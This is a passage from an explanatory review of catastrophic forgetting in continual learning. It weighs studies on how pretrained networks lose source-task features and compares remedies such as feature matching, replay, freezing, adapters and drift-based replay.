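Here η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay strength. The formula applies once the network fits its current data almost perfectly. With the values Lanzillotta and colleagues used for ResNet-18s with replay (η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0001), halving the feature would take about 69,000 steps. Boschini and colleagues' whole task stream took about 40,000 steps, at a tenth of that learning rate or less. With the same weight decay, the feature would have shrunk by at most 4%, so this mechanism alone probably can't explain a large loss there. Most of the damage would have to happen earlier in each task, while the network was still learning it.

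This work is less reassuring about the source task than its title suggests. Ordinary replay stores no source images, so it leaves the source classes unprotected. Lanzillotta and colleagues report negligible deep forgetting in pretrained networks, but they measured it on the stream tasks. If the pretrained features already separated the stream classes well, training on those classes added little that could be forgotten. The same networks could have lost much of their ability to separate the ImageNet classes.

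Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, look for lost knowledge in individual features. They treat each feature as a direction in a layer's activations, with a length that gives its strength. If a feature only turns, the head may misread it, but a new head can correct for this. A feature can also lose capacity, which means that it becomes harder to tell apart from other features. For feature i, with direction and strength φᵢ, the capacity is

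Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²

where the sum includes feature i itself. Suppose a layer has two features, (1, 0) and (0, 1). They don't overlap, so each has a capacity of 1. If the second turns to (0.6, 0.8), the first feature's capacity falls to 1 / (1 + 0.36) = 0.74. If the first then fades to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.41. Had there been no overlap, fading alone would have left it at 1.

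In this small example, a linear readout with weights (2, −1.5) still extracts the faded feature perfectly and ignores the other one, so Masip and colleagues' argument that later layers can't recover lost capacity is too strong here. The argument does apply when a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, or when noise is large relative to the faded feature. Low capacity, like a fall in kNN accuracy, is therefore a warning that information may be lost.

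They applied the idea to a small vision transformer trained on five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a separate head for each pair. They tracked features across checkpoints with a crosscoder, a second network that learns one set of features shared by all the checkpoints. They then rebuilt each old head to align with the current directions of the features it had relied on. If misalignment had been the only problem, this should have restored the old accuracy.

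Heads built from a formula, without training on the old images, improved performance mainly on the first task, which shared features with the second. The other tasks barely improved, and the researchers conclude that fading features were the main cause of forgetting. However, a trained probe could have amplified the faded features and might have recovered more performance. The researchers call the results preliminary, partly because crosscoders only approximate a network's features.

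In two earlier layers, the important features grew stronger during the stream. This is consistent with the small improvements in linear probe results for the early blocks of ResNets, and suggests that these layers can change a good deal without losing knowledge of the source task.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the probing tasks are. Separating 1,000 ImageNet classes requires many fine distinctions, so it is more likely to reveal damage than separating five CIFAR-10 classes, which requires only a few good features. Even the ResNet's least accurate block reached 64% on the CIFAR-10 task. Kim and Han found a larger absolute loss than the CIFAR-10 study (8.2 points against 5.72), although their starting accuracy was lower and their network had learned 500 extra classes in the meantime.

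Whether a readout can recover the old classes also depends on which layers it uses. Readouts that can use the whole network nearly always recover them, because the early layers keep features that suit almost any photograph. Only the last stage consistently loses information about them, and a new head would normally use the features from that stage.

Forgetting is harder to see when later tasks resemble the source task. The two halves of CIFAR-10 both contain animals and vehicles, and ImageNet already includes many birds, so later training still uses some of the old features. Later tasks with little in common with the source task would give a clearer test, but they might also disturb the old features less, since interference seems to be worst when tasks are moderately similar.

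Training settings may explain the sharpest contrast, which is between the two ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet. The one that kept most of its probe accuracy was trained on three tasks with a learning rate of 0.00001. Hess and colleagues trained the other, which quickly lost the advantage of pretraining, on 19 tasks. Their standard settings were 50 passes through each task and a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times higher with the same optimiser. Such settings made a large difference in the experiment by Hwang and colleagues. But no study has trained the same pretrained network on the same stream at both rates and probed the source task, so this explanation is only a plausible guess.

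The studies agree better once we separate three meanings of "knowledge of the source task". The old head often loses its ability to use the features quickly. A new classifier's ability to separate the classes declines more slowly, and mostly in the last stage. Knowledge that the network could have learned only from the source task may disappear almost completely, but the evidence for this comes from small tasks in networks without pretraining.

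### What the falling kNN curve supports

In the experiment by Boschini and colleagues, kNN accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell steadily at Layers 3 and 4. This is evidence that the layers lost specificity, because the kNN probe doesn't use the old head, so a misaligned head can't have caused the fall.

The fall in kNN accuracy on Tiny ImageNet is weaker evidence that the layer had lost the information. As the four-image example showed, shrinking one feature can ruin a kNN probe without affecting a linear one, and the fading that Masip and colleagues describe would have this effect. But the kNN and linear probes gave similar trends when Hess and colleagues tried both, and Kim and Han found a substantial loss with a retrained linear classifier in the same kind of network. The accuracy of a linear probe on Tiny ImageNet would probably have fallen too, though perhaps by less.

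The other studies would lead us to expect a loss at Layer 4. The fall at Layer 3 is more surprising, because Trivedi and Melwani found almost no change there, and the comparable block in the CIFAR-10 experiment lost only about a point. Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes may depend on finer features in the middle of the network than five or ten classes do. Or the kNN probe may have reacted to a change in scale that a linear probe would have corrected.

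The curve can't show how much knowledge specific to the source task remained at the end. An exclusion test could measure this, and Boschini and colleagues had already trained a network that could serve as the control, a randomly initialised ResNet-18 that learned the same stream without ever seeing Tiny ImageNet.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the pretrained network's kNN accuracy at Layer 4 fell from 22% to 12% over the stream, and the random network reached 9% after the same stream. The pretrained network would have lost 10 points, and only 3 of its remaining 12 would depend on pretraining. If the random network reached only 2%, 10 of those 12 points would depend on pretraining.

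## Does losing source features harm later tasks, and what preserves them?

Losing source features probably does some harm, since methods that keep a network close to its pretrained state often raise its accuracy across the sequence of tasks. The evidence that later tasks suffer more than earlier ones is much weaker.

Boschini and colleagues argue that training on the first tasks overwrites features that later tasks could have used, so later tasks gain less from pretraining. They didn't test this in their drift experiment, but the results of the method they built to prevent the loss are better evidence.

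### Pretraining still reduces forgetting

A pretrained network forgets less of the task sequence than one that starts from random weights, whatever happens to its source features. Mehta, Patil and colleagues (2021) compared the two under the same training settings in *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning*. They pretrained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet after removing 267 classes that overlapped with CIFAR-100, so the network couldn't benefit from having already seen them.

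One of their streams consisted of five very different datasets: CIFAR-10, handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and printed letters. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell from its peak by an average of 38.3 percentage points in the pretrained network and 51.5 in the randomly initialized one, even though the pretrained network's accuracy started higher and could fall further. On five similar tasks drawn from CIFAR-100, the pretrained network lost only about 7 points with plain fine-tuning, and replay did no better.

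These results are averages over the stream of tasks, so they don't contradict Boschini and colleagues. If pretraining helped by 20 points on the first task and 5 on the fourth, it would still help on average.

Mehta and colleagues explain the benefit by the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If w₁ is the network's weights after task 1 and Δw is the change during task 2, the loss on task 1 rises by approximately

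L₁(w₁ + Δw) − L₁(w₁) ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw ≤ ½ λ ‖Δw‖²

where H describes the curvature of task 1's loss at w₁ and λ is its largest eigenvalue, the curvature in the steepest direction. Suppose Δw has length 2. With λ = 1, the loss can rise by up to 2, but with λ = 0.05 it can rise by at most 0.1.

The pretrained and randomly initialized networks moved about equally far in weight space, but the loss on task 1 rose much less in the pretrained one. On the five-dataset stream, sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss can rise near the current weights, was 0.1 for the pretrained ResNet-18 and 2.1 for the random one. For a text network on a similar stream, the scores were much closer, at 28.3 with pretraining and 32.7 without, so flatness may explain less of the benefit of pretraining there.

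Mehta and colleagues measured flat regions of the loss for the stream tasks, but they didn't test the source task. Pretraining could therefore help a network retain the stream tasks even as it loses its source features.

Pretraining that reaches flatter regions of the loss landscape may also protect the source task. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes language models pretrained this way, then fine-tuned at a range of learning rates. The flatter models kept a lower loss on their pretraining data, which directly measures source knowledge, though this result is not from an image network.

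### What a network could use if it forgot nothing

Hess and colleagues estimated how much forgotten features could have helped with a new task. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on 19 small tasks in sequence and saved a copy after each one. They joined the features from all 19 copies and trained a linear probe on them for a twentieth task, which none of the copies had been trained on. For comparison, they trained a probe on the last copy alone, which is the ordinary fine-tuned network.

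Two sets of figures describe the result, and they start from different baselines.

| Improvement on the unseen task since | Fine-tuned network | Ensemble of saved copies |
|---|---|---|
| The end of the first task | 9.3% | 27.4% |
| Random weights | 24.9 points | 36.5 points |

The ensemble gained almost three times as much when measured from the first baseline, but only about one and a half times as much when measured from the second. The first ratio is larger because it excludes the large improvement from the first task that both share.

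The first and second rows also seem to use different units. The gap between the ensemble and the fine-tuned network is 18.1 in the first row and 11.6 in the second, which is possible only if the first row gives relative increases. If so, probe accuracy was about 45% with random weights and 64% after the first task, and by the end it was about 70% for the fine-tuned network and 82% for the ensemble.

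The ensemble's probe had 19 times as many features, which could have given it an unfair advantage. Hess and colleagues therefore compressed the ensemble's features to the size of a single network's. Accuracy fell slightly but was still clearly higher than the fine-tuned network's.

This is good evidence that the forgotten features would have helped with a new task. But the practical harm is probably smaller than 12 points, because a probe can't learn new features, while a network trained on the twentieth task could relearn some of the missing ones. The forgotten features also came from small stream tasks, and *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) warns that findings from networks trained from scratch may not carry over to large pretrained ones.

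Hess and colleagues also measured how well several standard methods kept useful features. Memory Aware Synapses penalises changes to weights that strongly affect the output, and PackNet reserves separate weights for each task.

| Method | Probe accuracy just after learning each task | Gain on the unseen task since random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.0% | 24.9 points |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5% | 24.7 points |
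| Replay, 100 images per class | 82.1% | 30.9 points |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 79.2% | 25.9 points |
| Learning without Forgetting | 85.2% | 32.1 points |
| PackNet | 79.2% | 19.5 points |
| Ensemble of saved copies | 86.4% | 36.5 points |

PackNet prevented all forgetting, yet its features helped least with the new task, probably because each task's weights served only that task. Keeping old features is therefore not enough if new tasks can't build on them. The best practical method was Learning without Forgetting, which constrains the network's outputs but lets its weights change.

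### How Transfer without Forgetting works

Boschini and colleagues' method, Transfer without Forgetting (TwF), restrains the network's activations. It works as follows:

1. Make two copies of the pretrained network. Freeze one, called the sibling, and train the other on the stream.
2. Pass each training image through both copies and record their activations at several layers.
3. Use a small trainable module to choose which of the sibling's activations the learning network should match. Its output is a mask of ones and zeros.
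4. Penalise the difference between the two networks wherever the mask is 1.
5. Store some of the stream images in a buffer, along with their labels, task numbers, masks and the network's outputs at the time.
6. When replaying an image, train the network to reproduce its label and stored output. Match its features to the sibling's again, and train the module to reproduce the stored mask.

The penalty in step 4 is

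feature loss = Σ_l ‖M_l ⊙ (h_l − ĥ_l)‖²

where h_l and ĥ_l are the activations of the learning network and the sibling at layer l, M_l is the mask, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The method first clips strongly negative values in ĥ_l.

For example, suppose the sibling's activations for an image are (3, 1) and the learning network's are (1, 2). The squared differences are 4 and 1, so the penalty is 5 without a mask. With the mask (1, 0), the penalty is 4, and the second feature can change freely. Without a mask, the penalty could make the network too rigid to learn the new classes.

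The module has one branch that scores channels and another that scores positions in the image. It adds their scores and converts the result into a mask of on-or-off choices. The module could reduce the penalty to zero by switching everything off, so another loss term encourages different masks for different images. Some of the module's layers also adjust to the task number, which helps keep new tasks from disturbing the masks for old ones.

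After training, the developer can discard the sibling and the masks, and the finished network doesn't need a label identifying each image's task.

TwF doesn't try to preserve the source task. It compares the two networks only on stream images, so their responses to Tiny ImageNet photos could still drift apart. Boschini and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the network can forget the source classes as long as the underlying features help with new ones.

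### Which parts of the method help

The next table gives class-incremental accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 after pretraining on Tiny ImageNet. DER++ replays stored examples and trains the network to match the outputs stored with them, so it resembles TwF without the sibling network. iCaRL also trains the network to reproduce its earlier outputs, and it assigns each image to the class whose average features are closest to the image's own.

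| Method | 500 stored images | 2,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|
| DER++ | 43.65% | 58.05% |
| iCaRL | 56.00% | 58.10% |
| TwF | 56.83% | 64.46% |

With the smaller buffer of 500 stored images, TwF beat DER++ by 13 points but iCaRL by less than one. iCaRL also forgot less, with accuracy on earlier tasks falling 19.27 points from its peak, compared with 23.89 for TwF. TwF had a clear lead over iCaRL only with the larger buffer. When the buffer is small, a network can therefore do about as well without a frozen copy of the pretrained model.

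Boschini and colleagues then removed parts of TwF to see what each contributed.

| Parts used | No buffer | 500 stored images | 2,000 stored images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of labels and outputs | Not applicable | 44.01% | 57.84% |
| Replay and feature matching | Not applicable | 55.50% | 63.53% |
| Replay, feature matching and varied masks | Not applicable | 56.83% | 64.46% |
| Feature matching | 49.14% | 50.20% | 50.22% |
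| Feature matching and varied masks | 49.74% | 50.88% | 50.52% |

Feature matching added 11.5 points to replay with the small buffer and 5.7 with the large one. Encouraging varied masks added about one more point.

The most surprising result is that feature matching scored 49.74% without a buffer, while elastic weight consolidation scored only 10.95%. Boschini and colleagues conclude that preserving pretrained features is much more effective than penalising changes to important weights. But a network trained without replay usually fails this test, as it did with Learning without Forgetting, because it can't choose between old and new classes. It is unclear how feature matching solves so much of this problem.

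Matching helped least on a stream of 200 bird species, which a ResNet-50 learned after pretraining on ImageNet. It raised the accuracy of replay by 2.5 percentage points with 400 stored images and by 0.5 with 1,000. We might expect source features to help most here, because each species has only about 30 photos. The paper gives two accuracies for the complete method with 400 images, 57.78% and 59.67%, so differences of a point or two there may mean little.

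### Other ways to protect the pretraining

If retaining source knowledge helps, other ways of retaining it should help too. Boschini and colleagues tested two by adding them to DER++.

One was a version of elastic weight consolidation that pulls the network towards its pretrained weights:

penalty = λ Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i*)²

Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i* is its pretrained value, and F_i estimates how much the source task depends on that weight. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.5 if F_i is 10 but only 0.025 if F_i is 0.1. The penalty raised accuracy on Split CIFAR-100, especially when the model was told which task each image belonged to, though by less than TwF did. Using it requires access to the source data once, to estimate F_i, and about as much memory as TwF.

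The other approach gave part of the 2,000-image buffer to Tiny ImageNet. This also beat DER++ alone, even though every source image replaced a stream image. Because the network had to keep recognising the source classes, this result is some of the best evidence that keeping source knowledge helps the network learn the stream.

Still, the Tiny ImageNet photos might have helped simply as extra training data. Replaying them to a network that started from random weights would test this. If they helped that network just as much, the benefit couldn't come from protecting pretrained features.

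TwF did better than replaying source images. Boschini and colleagues suggest that replay devotes part of the network's training to source classes that are never needed for the stream.

These comparisons report only the average accuracy over the stream, so they don't show which tasks benefited. If overwriting features harms later tasks more than earlier ones, protecting those features should help the tenth task more than the second.

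### Are source features responsible for the gain?

The feature penalty could also help because its target is fixed. Matching a frozen network's features restrains drift even if those features aren't especially useful, and less drift could protect what the network being trained has learned from earlier stream tasks.

Boschini and colleagues partly tested this by pretraining on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, before training on Split CIFAR-100. The table gives class-incremental accuracy with 2,000 stored images.

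| Source task | DER++ | TwF | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 58.05% | 64.46% | 6.41 points |
| SVHN | 52.29% | 56.15% | 3.86 points |

"Transfer without Forgetting" presents the gain after pretraining on SVHN as further evidence that TwF identifies which source features are worth transferring. Digits and animals share some features, such as edges. But if TwF worked mainly by transferring source knowledge, we would expect a much smaller gain from such a different source task. More than half of the gain remained, which a general restraint on feature change explains at least as easily.

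The remaining 2.55 points are better evidence for transfer. Tiny ImageNet was a better source task than SVHN with either method, but its advantage grew from 5.76 points with DER++ to 8.31 with TwF. TwF therefore seems to make some use of what the network learned from the source task, unless the difference comes from chance or the choice of settings.

A clearer test would replace the sibling with an untrained, frozen network, or with a copy saved after the first stream task. If either worked equally well, the benefit wouldn't depend on pretrained features.

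Boschini and colleagues also don't show CKA or kNN curves for TwF, although they used both to argue that ordinary replay loses the pretraining. So we don't know whether TwF kept Layer 4 close to its pretrained state, or whether kNN accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell more slowly. TwF could have improved accuracy while losing just as much of the source task.

### Stabilising the deep layers

Replay and weight penalties can reduce drift. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh and colleagues trained networks on one half of CIFAR-10 and then the other, with different amounts of replay or different strengths of elastic weight consolidation. Stronger protection preserved more accuracy on the first half and raised CKA between the representations before and after training on the second half, most of all in the deeper layers.

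The replay buffer in this experiment stored images from the first half, which was the source task. Ordinary replay on a pretrained network stores only stream images, so it may not stabilise the network's responses to source images in the same way.

The deep layers don't always have to stay the same to prevent forgetting. When Ramasesh and colleagues rotated one task's features so that they barely overlapped with the other's, the final weights changed a lot but the network forgot almost nothing. Large parameter drift can therefore be harmless, but this doesn't show that large representation drift is, because the final layer's response to old images hardly changed. A method based on this idea would have to steer new learning into directions that old images don't use, which becomes harder as the network learns more tasks.

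### Freezing the backbone

The surest way to keep source features is to freeze the backbone, and this works well when the pretrained features already suit the later tasks. *SAILS* (2026) describes earlier work in which a frozen network beat more complex continual learning methods by assigning each image to the class with the nearest average features. However, a frozen backbone can't learn features it lacks. A compromise called APER adapts a copy of the network to the first task, then uses features from both the original and the adapted copy.

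Saqib, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *What to Preserve, Where to Adapt*, measured how much freezing reduced performance in a convolutional network that outlines organs and tumours in medical scans. The network, which had a separate head for each task, first learned to outline structures of the uterus in MRI scans, then tumours in a different kind of scan.

The network, a U-Net, shrinks an image through a series of encoder blocks and enlarges it again through matching decoder blocks. Shortcuts connect each encoder block to its matching decoder block. The researchers first trained only the middle block, then unfroze the encoder-decoder pairs on either side of it, one pair at a time. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the network's outlines overlap with the correct ones.

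| Trainable part of the backbone | Weights (millions) | Loss on the old task | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle block | 5.5 | −0.001 | 0.280 |
| Middle block and one pair | 19.8 | 0.018 | 0.606 |
| Middle block and two pairs | 33.9 | 0.271 | 0.733 |
| Middle block and three pairs | 42.5 | 0.632 | 0.786 |
| Whole backbone | 44.4 | 0.640 | 0.866 |

A network trained only on the old task scored about 0.65 on average, so a drop of 0.64 is an almost complete loss of performance on that task. The network could learn a fair amount about the new task with little forgetting, but reaching its best score on the new task meant forgetting the old one.

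The average change per weight was similar in all five cases, so it didn't predict the forgetting. The location and number of changed weights mattered more. But the researchers unfroze encoder and decoder blocks together, so the results don't show whether early or late blocks did the damage. The whole-backbone run also used a slightly different training procedure.

### Smaller learning rates and adapters

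A smaller learning rate can offer a better trade-off. Saqib and colleagues tested several rates with the middle block and two pairs unfrozen. They also tried a separate rate for each block, with lower rates for blocks whose gradients were large relative to their weights.

| Learning rate | Loss on the old task | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.271 | 0.733 |
| 0.005 | 0.140 | 0.731 |
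| 0.0025 | 0.098 | 0.738 |
| Separate rate for each block | 0.025 | 0.718 |

Reducing the learning rate to a quarter cut forgetting by almost two-thirds without harming the new task. Using separate learning rates cut it further, with a small drawback. These figures come from one training run, but the average loss over three runs was also much lower with separate rates (0.045) than with the ordinary rate (0.363).

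This remedy failed when the whole backbone could change. Separate learning rates cut the average change per weight by more than half, but the loss on the old task remained 0.640, so slower training does not always prevent forgetting.

The same study tested replay and elastic weight consolidation on a sequence of three datasets. Storing 10% of the earlier scans for replay reduced the loss on the first task from 0.640 to 0.230, and storing 25% reduced it to 0.146. Elastic weight consolidation with a strong penalty reduced it to 0.004, but the network then learned the later tasks poorly.

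Adapters leave most pretrained weights frozen and train a small number of new ones. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares this approach with full fine-tuning in text networks. Full fine-tuning caused much more drift, most clearly in the deepest layer. The proposed explanation is that, with most weights frozen, training on later tasks can't change the network enough to overwrite earlier solutions. Freezing also limits how much the network can learn from later tasks, so adapters should work best when new tasks require only small changes to existing features.

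### Protecting only some directions

Penalties towards pretrained weights can also be more selective. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests a penalty that protects only the strongest directions in each weight matrix of a language model:

penalty = λ ‖Uᵀ(W − W₀)V‖²_F

W₀ and W are the matrix before and after the change. The columns of V are the k input directions that W₀ amplifies most, and the columns of U are the corresponding output directions. The network can freely change how it handles other directions.

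The researchers fine-tuned the language model Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and then tested it on other subjects. Its average score on those subjects fell from 54.08 to 52.66 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 53.41 with the penalty. The penalty also led to a higher average mathematics score, 39.20 compared with 37.81.

However, protecting too many directions limited learning. Protecting all of them turns the method into an ordinary penalty on any change from the pretrained weights. On Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning without the penalty raised the average score on other subjects from 41.57 to 43.31, so the penalty had little overall loss to prevent.

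### Choosing source images by their drift

When the source data are available, drift can help decide which images to replay. Theofilou, Thota and colleagues (2025), in *Stable-Drift*, trained networks to detect Covid-19 in chest scans from one hospital and then adapted them to another. They first fine-tuned a test copy without protection. For every image from the old hospital, they measured the change in its activations as

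drift = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over the last two layers

They gave priority to patients whose images had drifted most and stored up to 30 images from each, filling a buffer with about 10% of the old training images. They then went back to the original network and trained it on the new hospital's images and the buffer. The table gives accuracy per patient for a ResNet-50 and for Swin, a vision transformer.

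| Training | ResNet-50, old hospital | ResNet-50, new hospital | Swin, old hospital | Swin, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old hospital only | 93.17% | 88.66% | 94.24% | 88.17% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 71.58% | 69.87% | 51.80% | 95.31% |
| Random replay | 87.29% | 79.01% | 92.21% | 90.70% |
| Replay chosen by drift | 88.13% | 89.29% | 92.45% | 93.75% |

Replaying source images prevented most of the forgetting, but choosing them by drift added little. On the old hospital's data, drift-based replay beat random replay by 0.84 points with the ResNet-50 and 0.24 points with Swin. With 281 test patients, the ResNet-50 difference amounts to between two and three patients, and the Swin difference to less than one. When the researchers scored individual images instead of patients, the ResNet-50 did slightly worse with drift-based replay than with random replay.

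Accuracy is a poor measure of the seemingly larger improvements on the new hospital's data, because 395 of the 448 test patients didn't have Covid-19. A network that classified every patient as negative would score 88.17%, and the ResNet-50 with drift-based replay scored only about one point more.

It is also unclear which measure of drift works best. Theofilou and colleagues favour averaging drift over two layers, but the ResNet-50 was more accurate on the old hospital's data, at 90.29%, when they measured drift in only the last layer. Its accuracy on the new hospital's data was then only 81.03%.
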